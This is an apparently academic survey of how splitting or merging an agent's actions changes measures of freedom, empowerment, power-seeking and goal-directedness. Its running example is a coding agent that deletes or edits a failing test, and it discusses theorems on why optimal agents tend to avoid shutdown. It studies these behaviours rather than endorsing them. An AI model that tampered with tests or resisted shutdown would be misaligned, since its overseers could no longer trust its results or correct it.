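The evaluator now refines the outcome set by also recording whether the test is in the saved version:

| | User saves every change | User saves only marked changes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete with the shell | Gone from both | Gone from the folder only |
| Delete with version control | Gone from both | Gone from both |
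| Leave the test alone | Kept in both | Kept in both |

No duplicate rows or columns remain, so nothing merges. The agent has three options instead of two, and if it chooses at random, it deletes the test two thirds of the time instead of half.

Refining the outcome set can separate rows but never merge them, because two rows that match in every detail still match when some details are left out. A finer outcome set therefore never gives fewer options. It is also easier to convert a fine matrix to a coarse one than the reverse. The coarse entry "Deleted" doesn't show whether the saved version still contains the test, so the evaluator needs more information to fill in the finer matrix.

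The number of options also depends on which columns we include. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a driver who rates her possible journeys. The seaside road is worth 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun, while the highway is worth 5 in any weather. These rows differ, so she has two options. If we assume that the weather is cloudy, only the column with 5 for both roads remains, and the two options merge. They merge only because the entries are ratings. If the entries recorded which road she took, the rows would differ in any weather.

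We can also move the boundary between the agent and its environment by treating the coding agent and the user as a team. The team chooses both what to do with the test and how to save the project, so it has 3 × 2 = 6 joint options. These lead to only three outcomes in the finer outcome set and two in the coarser one.

### The action redundancy score

We can also keep duplicate actions on the list and measure how much they overlap. *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) introduces a score for this, intended to fix a problem with a common training method. The method encourages agents to explore by giving them a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly they spread their choices. But if several actions lead to the same state, an agent that chooses evenly among actions reaches that state too often.

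When every action has a certain result, the action redundancy score of an action is the total probability that the agent gives to other actions leading to the same next state:

η(s, a) = the sum of π(b | s) over all actions b ≠ a that lead from s to the same state as a

Here π(b | s) is the probability that the agent picks b in state s. In the failing-test example, suppose the agent picks uniformly among six actions (fixing, asking, editing and three ways of deleting) and the evaluator records only the files. The shell's remove command has a score of 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3, because the agent picks each of the other two deletion commands with probability 1/6. Fixing the bug has a score of 0.

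Baram and colleagues then replace the usual bonus for an action, −log π(a | s), with −log(π(a | s) + η(s, a)). With natural logarithms, the usual bonus is 1.79 for each of the six commands. The new bonus is still 1.79 for fixing, but only 0.69 for each deletion command. This has the same effect as merging the duplicates and rewarding the agent for spreading its choices evenly over the merged list. The agent earns the same bonus whether it divides its deletions among the three commands or always uses the same one. Empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next, ignores duplicates in a similar way.

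The score depends on how the agent behaves, so it isn't a count of duplicates. If the agent never uses the other two deletion commands, the shell's command scores 0 even though those duplicates are still available.

To estimate the score, Baram and colleagues train a model to predict which action an agent took from the states before and after it. If the test has disappeared, the model can't distinguish between the three commands, which shows that they are equivalent. The method also works when results are uncertain. An action's redundancy then depends on how much more probable the action becomes once we know the next state. In the example, the test's disappearance raises the probability of the shell's command from 1/6 to 1/3, a ratio of 2. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69, the same as the new bonus.

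One of their algorithms treats actions as equivalent if the model gives each of them a probability above a threshold. This can fail when there are many duplicates. If an agent uses 20 identical commands equally often, even a perfect model gives each of them a probability of only 5%, so none of them would pass a threshold of 10%.

Baram and colleagues tested the approach in three settings:

- **A grid with four rooms.** The agent started in the bottom right corner and had 100 steps to reach a goal in the top left. The researchers repeated the action "right" up to at least 35 times on its list. With 35 copies, a random agent would move right 92% of the time. As the number of copies grew, an agent trained with the usual bonus stopped reaching the goal, while the agent with the corrected bonus still reached it.
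- **Atari games.** In most of the games, the researchers replaced the list of actions with every sequence of two actions, so the list for *Breakout* grew from 4 entries to 16. A standard agent often gained nothing from the longer list, but the agent that allowed for redundancy generally improved.
- **Simulated robots.** The correction helped considerably when the robot earned a reward only after travelling a certain distance. It made little difference when the robot earned rewards all along the way.

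These results show that duplicate actions can hinder learning. But the researchers judged the method by how well the agents performed, so the results don't establish that the merged list is the right one for counting an agent's options.

Merging duplicates can also change which action an agent takes. *WebOperator* (2025) describes a web-browsing agent that generates several candidate actions and scores each one. If actions A and C score 0.4 each and action B scores 0.5, the agent would normally choose B. But if A and C are equivalent, the system adds their scores, and the combined 0.8 beats B. Adding the scores makes sense if they are like votes, but not if they estimate how good each result would be, because finding two ways to reach a result shouldn't double its score.

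*WebOperator* merges identical commands, and text entries that become identical after the text is standardised. It also merges all the actions that end the task, on the grounds that only the one with the highest score can be used. These actions might have different effects, such as giving the user different answers.

### Macro-actions and grain over time

Merging actions by effect determines which ones count as the same, but an evaluator also has to decide how long an action lasts. A macro-action is several steps treated as one action. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) defines it by the states in which the agent can start it, a rule for choosing each step, and the probability of stopping in each state. In one of Abel's examples, a macro-action takes an agent from the corner of a room to a doorway in seven steps, but the agent makes only one choice.

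Abel defines action abstraction as replacing an agent's single-step actions with a set of macro-actions. This can make planning and learning faster, but the agent may lose the ability to behave well. If its only macro-actions lead to doorways, it can't stop at something valuable in the middle of a room. A designer can avoid this by keeping the single-step actions in the set, since each one is a macro-action that ends after one step. But a larger set gives the agent more to search through and can slow its learning.

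On Dean and colleagues' grid of two rows and two columns, we can choose the length of an action and whether to merge by effect independently of each other. There are five single actions and 5 × 5 = 25 sequences of two. The sequences have only four different effects: staying put, changing row, changing column, or changing both. Each combination of choices gives a different number of options or a different baseline for how often a random agent ends where it started:

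| Length of an action | Merge by effect? | Options | Random agent ends where it started |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | No | 5 | 20% |
| One step | Yes | 3 | 33% |
| Two steps | No | 25 | 36% |
| Two steps | Yes | 4 | 25% |

Macro-actions can also differ in how long they take. Suppose two lead to the same doorway, one in seven steps and the other in nine. They merge if we compare only where they end. But a common model that Abel describes multiplies the probability of arriving after k steps by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor that expresses a preference for earlier rewards. If γ = 0.9, the doorway gets a weight of 0.48 for the shorter route and 0.39 for the longer one, so the macro-actions stay separate. In this model, the preference for earlier rewards therefore affects which actions merge.

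### Whether merging by effect avoids value judgements

Once someone has chosen the outcome set and the circumstances to consider, they can test for exact effect equivalence without any information about preferences. Two evaluators who use the same matrix will merge the same commands, even if one approves of deleting tests and the other condemns it.

However, we can obtain any partition of the actions by choosing a suitable outcome set. We decide which actions we want to group together, create one outcome for each group, and record only which of these outcomes occurred. Merging by effect then returns exactly the groups we started with. In the failing-test example, if the fix is certain to work, different outcome sets give the following results:

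| What the outcome set records | Options after merging | Random baseline for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| The files and the exact command | 6 | 67% |
| Only the files | 4 | 50% |
| Whether the agent fixed the bug, asked or tampered | 3 | 33% |
| Whether all the tests pass | 2 | None |

Recording whether the agent tampered brings the evaluator's values into the outcome set. If we record only whether the tests pass, the outcome set reflects the designer's reward, and fixing the bug, editing the test and deleting the test all fall into the same class. Tampering is then no longer a separate class, so we can't calculate its share.

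An outcome set can also contain the agent's preferences. In another example from Garrabrant and colleagues, an agent can ask for chocolate or not. An apple or an orange is always available, and sometimes chocolate is too. They replace each snack with how much the agent enjoys it, which is 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate. This removes the difference between apples and oranges, but asking and not asking remain separate options. If the agent enjoyed all three snacks equally, every entry would be the same and its two options would merge.

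An evaluator can choose an outcome set based on what a model needs to make predictions, without relying on anyone's values. Suppose the evaluator wants to predict only which files will be in the working folder. If the user saves the marked changes and later restores the saved version, a test deleted with the shell's command comes back, but one deleted with the version-control command doesn't. The model therefore has to record whether a deletion was marked. This can justify a finer outcome set, but the evaluator still has to choose to predict the folder's contents and decide how far ahead to look.

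Serafini, Barbosa and colleagues (2021), in *On some foundational aspects of human centered Artificial Intelligence*, define an action by an AI agent that works with people as something whose effects on the environment are "directly relevant for the humans in the environment". Under this definition, an agent that classifies a document doesn't perform an action until it tells someone the result. Deciding to do something isn't an action either, whereas Hedden thought an agent's options consist only of decisions.

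Serafini and colleagues accept that they have no formal definition of relevance. They don't count controlling a satellite's path as human-centred, although it might affect television viewers, whereas granting someone a mortgage is clearly relevant to that person. A household robot that plugs itself in to charge is a harder case, because it might drain the home's solar battery and leave too little power to cook dinner. Two evaluators could agree on everything the robot did to the house but disagree about whether it had performed an action. Serafini and colleagues also don't specify when two relevant actions are the same.

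The choice of what to record may affect whether an agent is acting at all. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent has to be the source of its own actions, and that whether it is depends on a frame, a set of choices made in advance. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball isn't the source of its fall. Drawing on a causal theory by Kenton and colleagues, the paper claims that one plausible choice of variables can identify an agent where another doesn't. For example, suppose a coding agent deletes a test. A model that includes only the user's instruction and the state of the file has no variable for the coding agent's choice, but a model that also includes its command might identify the coding agent as an agent.

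Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. They also call the choice of variables arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than that the answer depends on that choice. One set of variables might better predict the effects of changing the agent's instructions, which would be a reason to prefer it that doesn't appeal to values.

### Actions with nearly the same effects

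Measured effects are rarely identical, so an evaluator may want to merge actions whose effects are close enough. This requires a distance measure and a threshold. Asadi and colleagues sum the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities and compare the total with a chosen threshold. They set another threshold for the difference in average reward, and note that other distance measures would also work.

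Near-equality isn't transitive, which means that A can be close to B and B close to C without A being close to C. Suppose the coding agent can download its package from three servers, and the evaluator merges downloads whose distance is at most 0.12:

| | Chance of success | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Server A | 70% | 30% |
| Server B | 75% | 25% |
| Server C | 80% | 20% |

The distance between A and B is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10, and so is the distance between B and C. Both pairs are close enough to merge, but A and C are not, because the distance between them is 0.20. The evaluator could merge A with B, merge B with C, or merge all three because B links them. An agent that picks a class at random and then a server at random within it uses C half the time in the first case, a quarter of the time in the second and a third in the last. Asadi and colleagues claim that their relation is an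 equivalence relation only when both thresholds are zero.

The same problem arises in *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (2026), which groups states by the best actions to take in them. Grouping states with exactly the same best actions gives a single partition, but grouping states that share at least one best action allows several. For example, if the best actions are "right" or "down" in one state, only "down" in another and only "right" in a third, the first state could join either of the others, but those two share no best action.

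An evaluator can avoid overlapping groups by sorting success rates into fixed ranges, but then has to decide where each range begins. Ranges of 65–74% and 75–84% put B with C, while ranges of 70–79% and 80–89% put B with A.

When every action has only one possible result, adding up differences in probability without Asadi and colleagues' reordering puts any two actions with different results at the maximum distance of 2. Deleting a test is then as far from deleting the test and adding a blank line to another file as it is from erasing the whole project. To treat the blank line as a small difference, the evaluator needs a distance between the states themselves. Counting the characters that differ would give such a distance without relying on anyone's preferences, but it would treat a one-character change that breaks the program as smaller than a long change to a comment.

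## Measures that depend on the number of options

Some measures take the number of options as an input, so listing the same command twice can change the result. Economists ran into this problem when they tried to measure how much freedom a set of options gives someone. It also affects several measures of the power and goal-directedness of artificial agents.

### Pattanaik and Xu's theorem

In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, the economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990) asked how to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer. Write A ≽ B if set A offers at least as much freedom as set B, A ≻ B if it offers more, and A ∼ B if they offer the same amount. The ranking is transitive and satisfies three axioms:

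- **Indifference between no-choice situations.** All sets with a single option offer the same freedom: {x} ∼ {y} for any x and y.
- **Strict monotonicity.** Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone: {x, y} ≻ {x} whenever x and y differ.
- **Independence.** Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change their ranking. If x is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}.

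Only one ranking satisfies all three: A ≽ B if and only if A has at least as many options as B. Pattanaik and Xu call this "the naive principle of simply counting". The proof builds up from small sets:

1. All sets with one option rank equally, by the first axiom.
2. Suppose all sets with n options rank equally, and take two sets A and B with n + 1 options each. If they share an option, remove it. The remaining sets have n options and rank equally, so by independence A and B do too.
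3. If A and B share nothing, replace one option in A with one from B. The new set shares an option with A and with B, so it ranks equally with both, and by transitivity A ∼ B.
4. Strict monotonicity gives {x, y} ≻ {x}. Adding the same further options to both sides shows that a set with one more option always ranks higher.

The result can be implausible, as in the failing-test example. Suppose one agent can fix the bug or ask the user, and another can only delete the test, using either the shell or the version-control system. By the first axiom, {fix} ∼ {shell}, and adding "ask" to both gives {fix, ask} ∼ {shell, ask}. Also by the first axiom, {ask} ∼ {version control}, and adding "shell" to both gives {shell, ask} ∼ {shell, version control}. Under the axioms, the two agents therefore have equal freedom, and the second has more if it can also delete the test with a line of Python.

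The independence axiom causes this problem. Being able to delete the test through version control adds a real option for an agent that can otherwise only fix the bug, but it adds almost nothing for an agent that can already delete the test with the shell.

The theorem also includes no rule for dividing the options. In *Freedom*, a set of lecture slides on such rankings, Ryan (2012) takes the set of options as given before introducing any axioms. The three deletion commands count as one option if an evaluator merges them before applying the theorem, and as three otherwise.

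### Weighting options by diversity or preference

One response is to give less weight to an option that resembles those already available. In 1992, the economist Martin Weitzman proposed a measure of diversity based on distances between items, with the conservation of species as his main application. Every single item has the same starting value. The diversity V of a larger set S is:

V(S) = the maximum, over every x in S, of V(S without x) + the distance from x to its nearest neighbour in the rest of S

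Suppose the starting value is 1, the two ways of deleting the test are 0.1 apart, and all other pairs of options are 1 apart. Then {fix, ask} has a diversity of 1 + 1 = 2, while {shell, version control} has a diversity of 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. Adding an exact duplicate of an option leaves the diversity unchanged, because the distance between the two is 0.

This measure requires a distance between every pair of options. Biologists can use genetic distance for species, but commands have no obvious equivalent.

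Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe proposed a different method in 2002. They give weights to attributes, and the diversity of a set is the total weight of the attributes that at least one of its members has. Suppose "repairs the bug", "consults the user" and "removes the test" have a weight of 1 each, and "marks the deletion for the next saved version" has a weight of 0.1. The results are again 2 and 1.1. Simple counting is the special case in which each option has one attribute that no other option shares, and all the weights are equal. Someone still has to choose the attributes and their weights, and these choices may reflect the evaluator's values.

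Another objection to counting, from Amartya Sen, is that if only the number of options matters, a choice among three terrible options gives as much freedom as a choice among three excellent ones. He argued that we can't judge how much freedom someone has without considering their preferences.

The simplest way to include preferences is to value a set by its best option. Duplicates then add nothing, but neither does any other option the person wouldn't choose. Sen's example of fasting shows that this leaves out freedom of choice. Someone who fasts has the option of eating, while someone who is starving doesn't, although both go without food. *Ranking Opportunity Sets* (Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu, 1994) ranks sets by both the person's preferences and the freedom of choice each set offers.

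Another proposal is to count only the options that a reasonable person might choose. In Pattanaik and Xu's 1998 version, an option counts if at least one reasonable set of preferences ranks it best among those available. This excludes terrible options when better ones are available, but it requires a judgement about which preferences are reasonable, much as Broome's principle did. It also doesn't remove duplicates, because two commands that tie for best under a reasonable set of preferences both count.

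### Carter's defence of measuring freedom without values

In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), the political philosopher Ian Carter argues that we should measure how free someone is without judging how valuable their options are. He holds that freedom has value beyond that of the particular things it lets us do, partly because we don't know what we will want later. If we weighted each option by its value, "she has more freedom" would mean little more than "she has better options", so we couldn't give her freedom as a reason why her situation is better.

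Carter still needs a way to divide actions, since people can describe what someone does in endlessly many ways. Like Davidson, he treats different descriptions of one event as descriptions of the same action. He measures the extent of the available actions by the physical movements they involve through equal-sized regions of space and time. This avoids judgements about value, but anyone using this method has to accept that physical extent is the right thing to measure.

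The philosopher Charles Taylor raised a well-known difficulty for value-free measures in 1979. He compared Britain with Albania, which had banned religion but probably had far fewer traffic lights. If we count the acts that each country restricts, Albania might be freer. On Carter's view, religious freedom can matter more than freedom from traffic lights without being a larger amount of freedom.

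Physical extent seems a poor guide to what software can do. Deleting a test and deleting a company's customer records may involve similar physical changes in a computer. An evaluator could count the bits changed instead, but this would give a large, unimportant file more weight than a short password.

### The red bus and the blue bus

Rankings of freedom make no predictions, so it is hard to test whether they treat duplicates correctly. Models of how people choose can be checked against what people do. One of the most common is the logit model, which gives each option a value V and predicts that a person will choose option i with probability:

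P(i) = e^V(i) ÷ the sum of e^V(j) over all available options j

Suppose a traveller values driving and taking a blue bus equally. The model predicts that she will choose each half the time. The bus company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its colour. All three options now have the same V, so the model predicts that she will choose each a third of the time. She would then take a bus for two thirds of her journeys, although she has gained only a choice of colour. Intuitively, she should still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time.

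The mistake comes from the form of the model, in which the ratio between the probabilities of two options doesn't depend on what else is available, as TU Berlin's *Discussion of modeling assumptions* explains. Driving and taking the blue bus were equally likely before the red bus was added, so the model keeps them equally likely, and the red bus takes the same share from both.

The nested logit model puts similar options into groups called nests. In the version in EPFL's *Nested logit models*, the probability of taking either bus is 1/(1 + 2^−r), where r is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the buses become closer substitutes:

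| r | Car | Red bus | Blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary logit) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 29% | 29% |
| Close to 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Bierlaire notes in *Nested logit* that each option belongs to exactly one nest, so the nests form a partition. The modeller chooses the nests but has to estimate r from data. If the new bus takes most of its passengers from the old one, r is close to 0. Travellers' choices therefore show how similar the buses are, so the modeller doesn't need to judge whether colour ought to matter. But this estimate uses the travellers' preferences, so it fails the second reading of "without normative or preference assumptions", which excludes the agent's preferences.

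A uniform random baseline is the logit model with the same V for every option. Listing three ways of deleting the test as separate actions raises the baseline probability of tampering, just as adding the red bus raises the predicted share of bus journeys.

### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much influence an agent's actions can have on what it later observes. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. They treated the environment as a communication channel, with the agent's action as the message sent and a later sensor reading as the message received. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

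empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions, of I(A; S′)

Here A is the action, S′ is the later sensor reading, and I(A; S′) is their mutual information, the number of bits that one reveals about the other.

Suppose an agent has three actions. Two of them delete a file and the third leaves it alone. Each action has a certain result, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the result, a measure of how evenly the two results are spread. If the agent picks uniformly among its actions, it deletes the file two thirds of the time, and the entropy is:

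−(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) = 0.92 bits

The entropy is highest when the two results are equally likely, which happens if the agent picks the third action half the time. Empowerment is therefore 1 bit, not log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. A duplicate never changes this maximum, because the agent can produce the same distributions of results without it. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that when there is no noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different sensor states that the actions can produce.

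Empowerment also doesn't need a threshold for deciding when actions with nearly the same effects count as one. If two servers supply the same package with success rates of 70% and 80%, the choice between them gives an agent only about 0.01 bits of empowerment, because the result is only weak evidence of which server it chose.

The answer still depends on the sensors. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality (2024)* gives the example of a robot that can push a box but can't sense where the box is. Pushing the box then adds nothing to the robot's empowerment. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the sensor is an explicit part of the model and selects which parts of the future state count. For the six commands in the failing-test example, assuming the fix always works, different sensors give:

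| What the sensors distinguish | Different results | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| The exact command | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| The contents of the files | 4 | 2 bits |
| Whether all the tests pass | 2 | 1 bit |

Choosing the sensors is the same decision as choosing an outcome set for effect equivalence. For example, sensors that record only the final files don't show that the agent disabled a test and then restored it.

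Empowerment can also count differences that nobody cares about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that an assistant told to maximise a person's empowerment may choose the wrong interface for them. For example, an interface with 1,024 colour schemes and no other functions gives the user 10 bits, while one with four useful commands gives 2 bits. To rule out the colour schemes, someone has to specify which results people might want.

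### Power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They draw a reward function at random, work out how well an agent could do from a given state if it acted optimally, and average over many such reward functions. Formally, the power of a state s is:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

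Here V\* is the best total reward the agent can get from s, γ is the discount factor, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't influence.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one final state has a power of 1/2, the average reward. If it can immediately move to either of two final states, it picks the better one, and its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With n such states, its power is n/(n + 1).

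Duplicate actions don't change these figures. Turner and colleagues represent an agent's options by how often each policy leads it to visit each state, so two actions with the same transition probabilities give the same options. Splitting a state can change the figures. Suppose a coding agent can either shut down or keep working until it reaches one of three final states. If the rewards are independent, shutting down is best for a quarter of reward functions. If the agent can also leave any of five messages when it shuts down, and each message counts as a different final state, shutting down is best for five-eighths of them. But if it can leave the same five messages in any of the four original final states, there are 20 final states, five of them shutdowns, and the share returns to a quarter. Splitting therefore doesn't change the share here if every final state is split into the same number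 of states.

The main theorems don't require random rewards. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every version made by swapping rewards between states. An action "tends to" be optimal if it is optimal under more of these versions than any alternative is. They prove that agents maximising average reward tend not to end up in any given final state when others are available. Shutting down usually prevents an agent from reaching any other final state, so these agents tend to avoid it.

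This vote gives equal weight to every version, although a designer wouldn't be equally likely to choose each one. Turner and colleagues recognise this and say their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the theorems beyond optimal agents to many other ways of making decisions, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes.

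An action that leads to a state with less power can also be more likely to be optimal. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, moving north leads to a state with a power of 3/4, and moving north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3. The north-east move is still optimal for two thirds of the random reward functions, because seeking power can be a detour.

Duplicates matter more for an agent that has to discover what its actions do. Turner and colleagues imagine a state with 10^(10^10) actions. One leads to a rare final state, another to a second rare state, and all the rest to a third. An agent that tries actions at random will almost certainly never find the two rare states. They therefore define a second version of power, based on the best policy the agent knows. The full example has five final states. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the agent's power is 1/2 when it acts at random,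 3/4 when it can reach all but the two rare states, and 5/6 when it can reach all five.

### Choices that lead to more choices

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also asks what an agent with random desires would do. He finds a bias towards choices that allow more choices later, but doubts that this shows AI is likely to cause a catastrophe.

In his main example, an agent called Sia can take that day's prize or wait for the next one, and the game ends once she takes a prize. Suppose there are five prizes. One plan takes the first prize, and the other four wait on day one. If Sia's desires are random and the result of each plan is certain, every plan is equally likely to be the best, so she waits on day one with probability 4/5. This assumes that Sia picks a plan and sticks to it. If she decides each day by predicting what she will do later, she compares the first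 prize with the best of the other four, and is again more likely to wait.

Whether duplicates matter depends on what Gallow calls "small world" and "grand world" decisions. In a grand world decision, a description of how things turn out always includes what Sia chose, so she can have desires about the choice itself. In a small world decision, two choices can lead to the same outcome. Suppose Sia can take the first prize with either hand:

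- In a small world that records only the prize, both ways of taking it lead to the same outcome. She still takes the first prize with probability 1/5.
- In a grand world, there are six plans, and two of them take the first prize. The probability rises to 1/3.

Gallow prefers grand worlds because a real agent might care about its actions as well as their results. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of π might not want to stop calculating to acquire resources. But he also assumes that Sia's desire for each outcome is independent of her desires for the others. This seems wrong for taking a prize with the left hand and taking it with the right. If her desires for these two outcomes were almost the same, the duplicate option would have little effect, as in the nested logit model when the two buses are close substitutes.

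Duplicating an act also weakens one of his general results, which is that in a grand world decision with n acts, Sia chooses any given act with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. Going from three acts to four lowers this guaranteed minimum from 25% to 12.5%, even if the fourth act is a copy of another.

Gallow points out that an option can lead to more choices later and still make survival less likely. Suppose an agent, Sia, can stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. More plans begin with Russian roulette than with staying safe, so an agent that picks a plan and sticks to it is much more likely to play.

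### Goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* scores how much better a goal predicts an agent's choices than a uniform guess does. For a single decision with n listed actions, the score is:

the average of [ln P(the agent's action, given the goal) − ln(1/n)]

The prediction P comes from a model in which the agent pursues the goal with some level of skill but otherwise acts as randomly as possible. The researcher picks the level of skill that best fits the agent's actual behaviour. For one decision, the model has the same form as the logit model. A mouse that can go left or right and heads towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If it always goes towards the cheese, it scores ln 2 = 0.69, the maximum for two actions.

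Duplicates change this score. Suppose the goal is to leave the failing test alone, and a coding agent always does so. The best model splits its choices evenly between fixing and asking, so the agent scores ln(1/2) − ln(1/4) = 0.69 on the list of four and ln(1/2) − ln(1/6) = 1.10 on the list of six.

The measure also gives a high score to an agent that consistently acts against a goal. An agent that always tampers scores 0.69 on the list of four but only ln(1/4) − ln(1/6) = 0.41 on the list of six. For agents this consistent, the score is minus the logarithm of the probability of choosing their behavior at random. Tampering is more likely by chance on the longer list, so avoiding it looks more deliberate and tampering looks less deliberate.

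*Measuring Goal-Directedness* interprets the score as the amount of evidence for a goal over purely random behaviour. The higher score is therefore correct if the alternative is an agent that picks commands at random. If the alternative is an agent that first decides whether to fix, ask, edit or delete, the relevant score is 0.69.

The score also depends on how the target is described. The researchers tested optimal agents in a small grid world and enlarged the goal area from one square to four in each direction. The agents' scores for the stated goal fell because more policies could reach it without aiming precisely. The researchers also warn that if the target includes the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy can get the maximum score, given a flexible enough set of utility functions. Shah identified the same problem with utility functions over whole histories. A target that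 excludes the agent's actions, such as the resulting state of the environment, avoids this problem.

### Measures of human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that AI systems should aim to increase people's power. They measure a person's power by the effective number of goals that the person can achieve:

W = log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals g, of V(g)^ζ

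V(g) is the probability that the person would achieve g if they tried, and ζ is a number above 1 that favours reliable control. With ζ = 2, a person who can achieve either of two goals with certainty has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. A person with a 50% chance of achieving each of four goals has log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits.

If people always choose the best action, a duplicate makes no difference, because it doesn't help them achieve anything new. But Heitzig and Potham also allow for human error. Part of their model of human choice has the logit form, so duplicates can change V(g). Suppose a person has two buttons, one for each of two goals, and presses the right one 80% of the time. Her power is log₂(0.8² + 0.8²) = 0.36 bits. If she gets a second button for the first goal, her chance of achieving that goal in the model rises to 89%, but her chance of achieving the second falls to 67%. Her power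 falls to log₂(0.89² + 0.67²) = 0.30 bits.

This could be realistic if the control panel actually has a second button, since a careless person is more likely to press a button when there are two of them. It would be a mistake if the modeller had merely listed "press with the left hand" and "press with the right hand" as separate actions.

Dividing goals more finely can raise or lower the measured power of someone who never makes mistakes. Suppose she can achieve either of two goals with certainty, which gives her 1 bit of power, and the modeller splits one goal in two. If she can choose which of the two new goals she achieves, her power rises to log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. If a coin toss decides between them, her power falls to log₂(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 0.58 bits.

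Heitzig and Potham advise against treating every final state as a separate goal, because the results would then change whenever someone made the model more detailed. They suggest using broader events that people might want as goals, possibly drawn from what language models have learned about human goals. The robot doesn't need to know what any particular person wants, but the list of goals still depends on a judgement about what people in general might care about.

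## Experiments on how people divide behaviour and options

Measures of freedom, power and goal-directedness start from a list of options or goals that somebody wrote. People also write rubrics for judging AI agents and label transcripts of what the agents did. Psychologists and philosophers have studied how consistently people divide behaviour and options, mostly using films, short stories and menus.

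### Marking where one action ends and the next begins

In 1973, the psychologist Darren Newtson introduced a method in which viewers watch a film of someone's behaviour and press a button whenever they think one action has ended and another has begun. Hard, Recchia and Tversky call these moments breakpoints in *The shape of action* (2011). The experimenter doesn't tell viewers what counts as an action, so the breakpoints reflect each viewer's own divisions.

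Even with so little guidance, viewers tend to press the button at similar moments, and they agree with their own earlier answers when they divide the same film again. Breakpoints usually fall where the person in the film starts or completes a goal, and they also coincide with physical changes. Hard and colleagues let people click through still pictures of everyday activities at their own pace and found that they looked longest at the breakpoints, where the pictures also changed most.

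People seem to divide behaviour even when nobody asks them to. In one study, viewers had their brains scanned while watching films, without knowing the study's purpose. They then watched the films again and marked the boundaries between units of behaviour, once for large units and once for small ones. Kurby and Zacks (2008), in *Segmentation in the perception and memory of events*, report that activity in several brain regions rises briefly at these boundaries. They also conclude that people divide events at several timescales at once and group smaller events into larger ones.

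Experimenters can therefore change the grain through their instructions. A viewer asked to mark large units might treat preparing dinner as one action, while a viewer asked to mark small units separates chopping a carrot from rinsing a dish. Neither is mistaken, so the method gives a count only after someone chooses the grain. The encyclopedia entry *Event perception* adds that observers' current goals and future plans affect how they perceive events. A reviewer checking an agent for security violations might notice boundaries that a reviewer checking whether it finished the task would miss.

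One theory is that people constantly predict what will happen next and perceive a boundary when their predictions fail. If this also applies to reading transcripts, an expert and a novice could divide the same transcript differently, because a routine command might surprise only the novice.

People can agree about breakpoints and still disagree about the total number of actions. Suppose two reviewers divide a transcript of 40 tool calls, which has 39 gaps where an action could end. The first reviewer marks 4 gaps and so counts 5 actions, while the second marks the same 4 plus another 8 and counts 13.

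- They give the same answer for 31 of the 39 gaps, or 79%.
- Two reviewers who marked 4 and 12 gaps at random would agree on 65% on average. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.795 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.
- The first reviewer counts 5 actions and the second counts 13. If each finds one action that involves tampering, the share of actions that are tampering is 20% for the first and 8% for the second.

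A study of how reviewers divide transcripts should therefore report the reviewers' totals as well as their agreement on boundaries. Results from films may not carry over to transcripts. The software has already split a transcript into tool calls, which could make reviewers agree more. But reviewers can't see a body change direction and may have to infer the agent's goals from text, which could make them agree less.

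### One action or two

Newtson's method shows where people put boundaries in time, but not whether they think that someone who operates a pump and thereby poisons a household has performed one action or two. Ulatowski tested the second question with 75 undergraduates in introductory philosophy classes at Weber State University in Utah.

Each student read one of two stories based on Anscombe's example. In one, Smith's job is to pump water to a house. Jones tells him that someone has found a way to contaminate the source with a deadly poison. Smith replies that he doesn't care and just wants to earn his pay. The people in the house drink the water and die. In the other story, the people in the house have severe infections, the water contains an antibiotic, and they live. Smith is just as indifferent.

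Ulatowski then asked whether operating the pump was "the same thing" as poisoning the inhabitants, or as saving them, or whether the two were distinct:

| Outcome | The same thing | Distinct |
|---|---|---|
| The inhabitants die | 61% | 39% |
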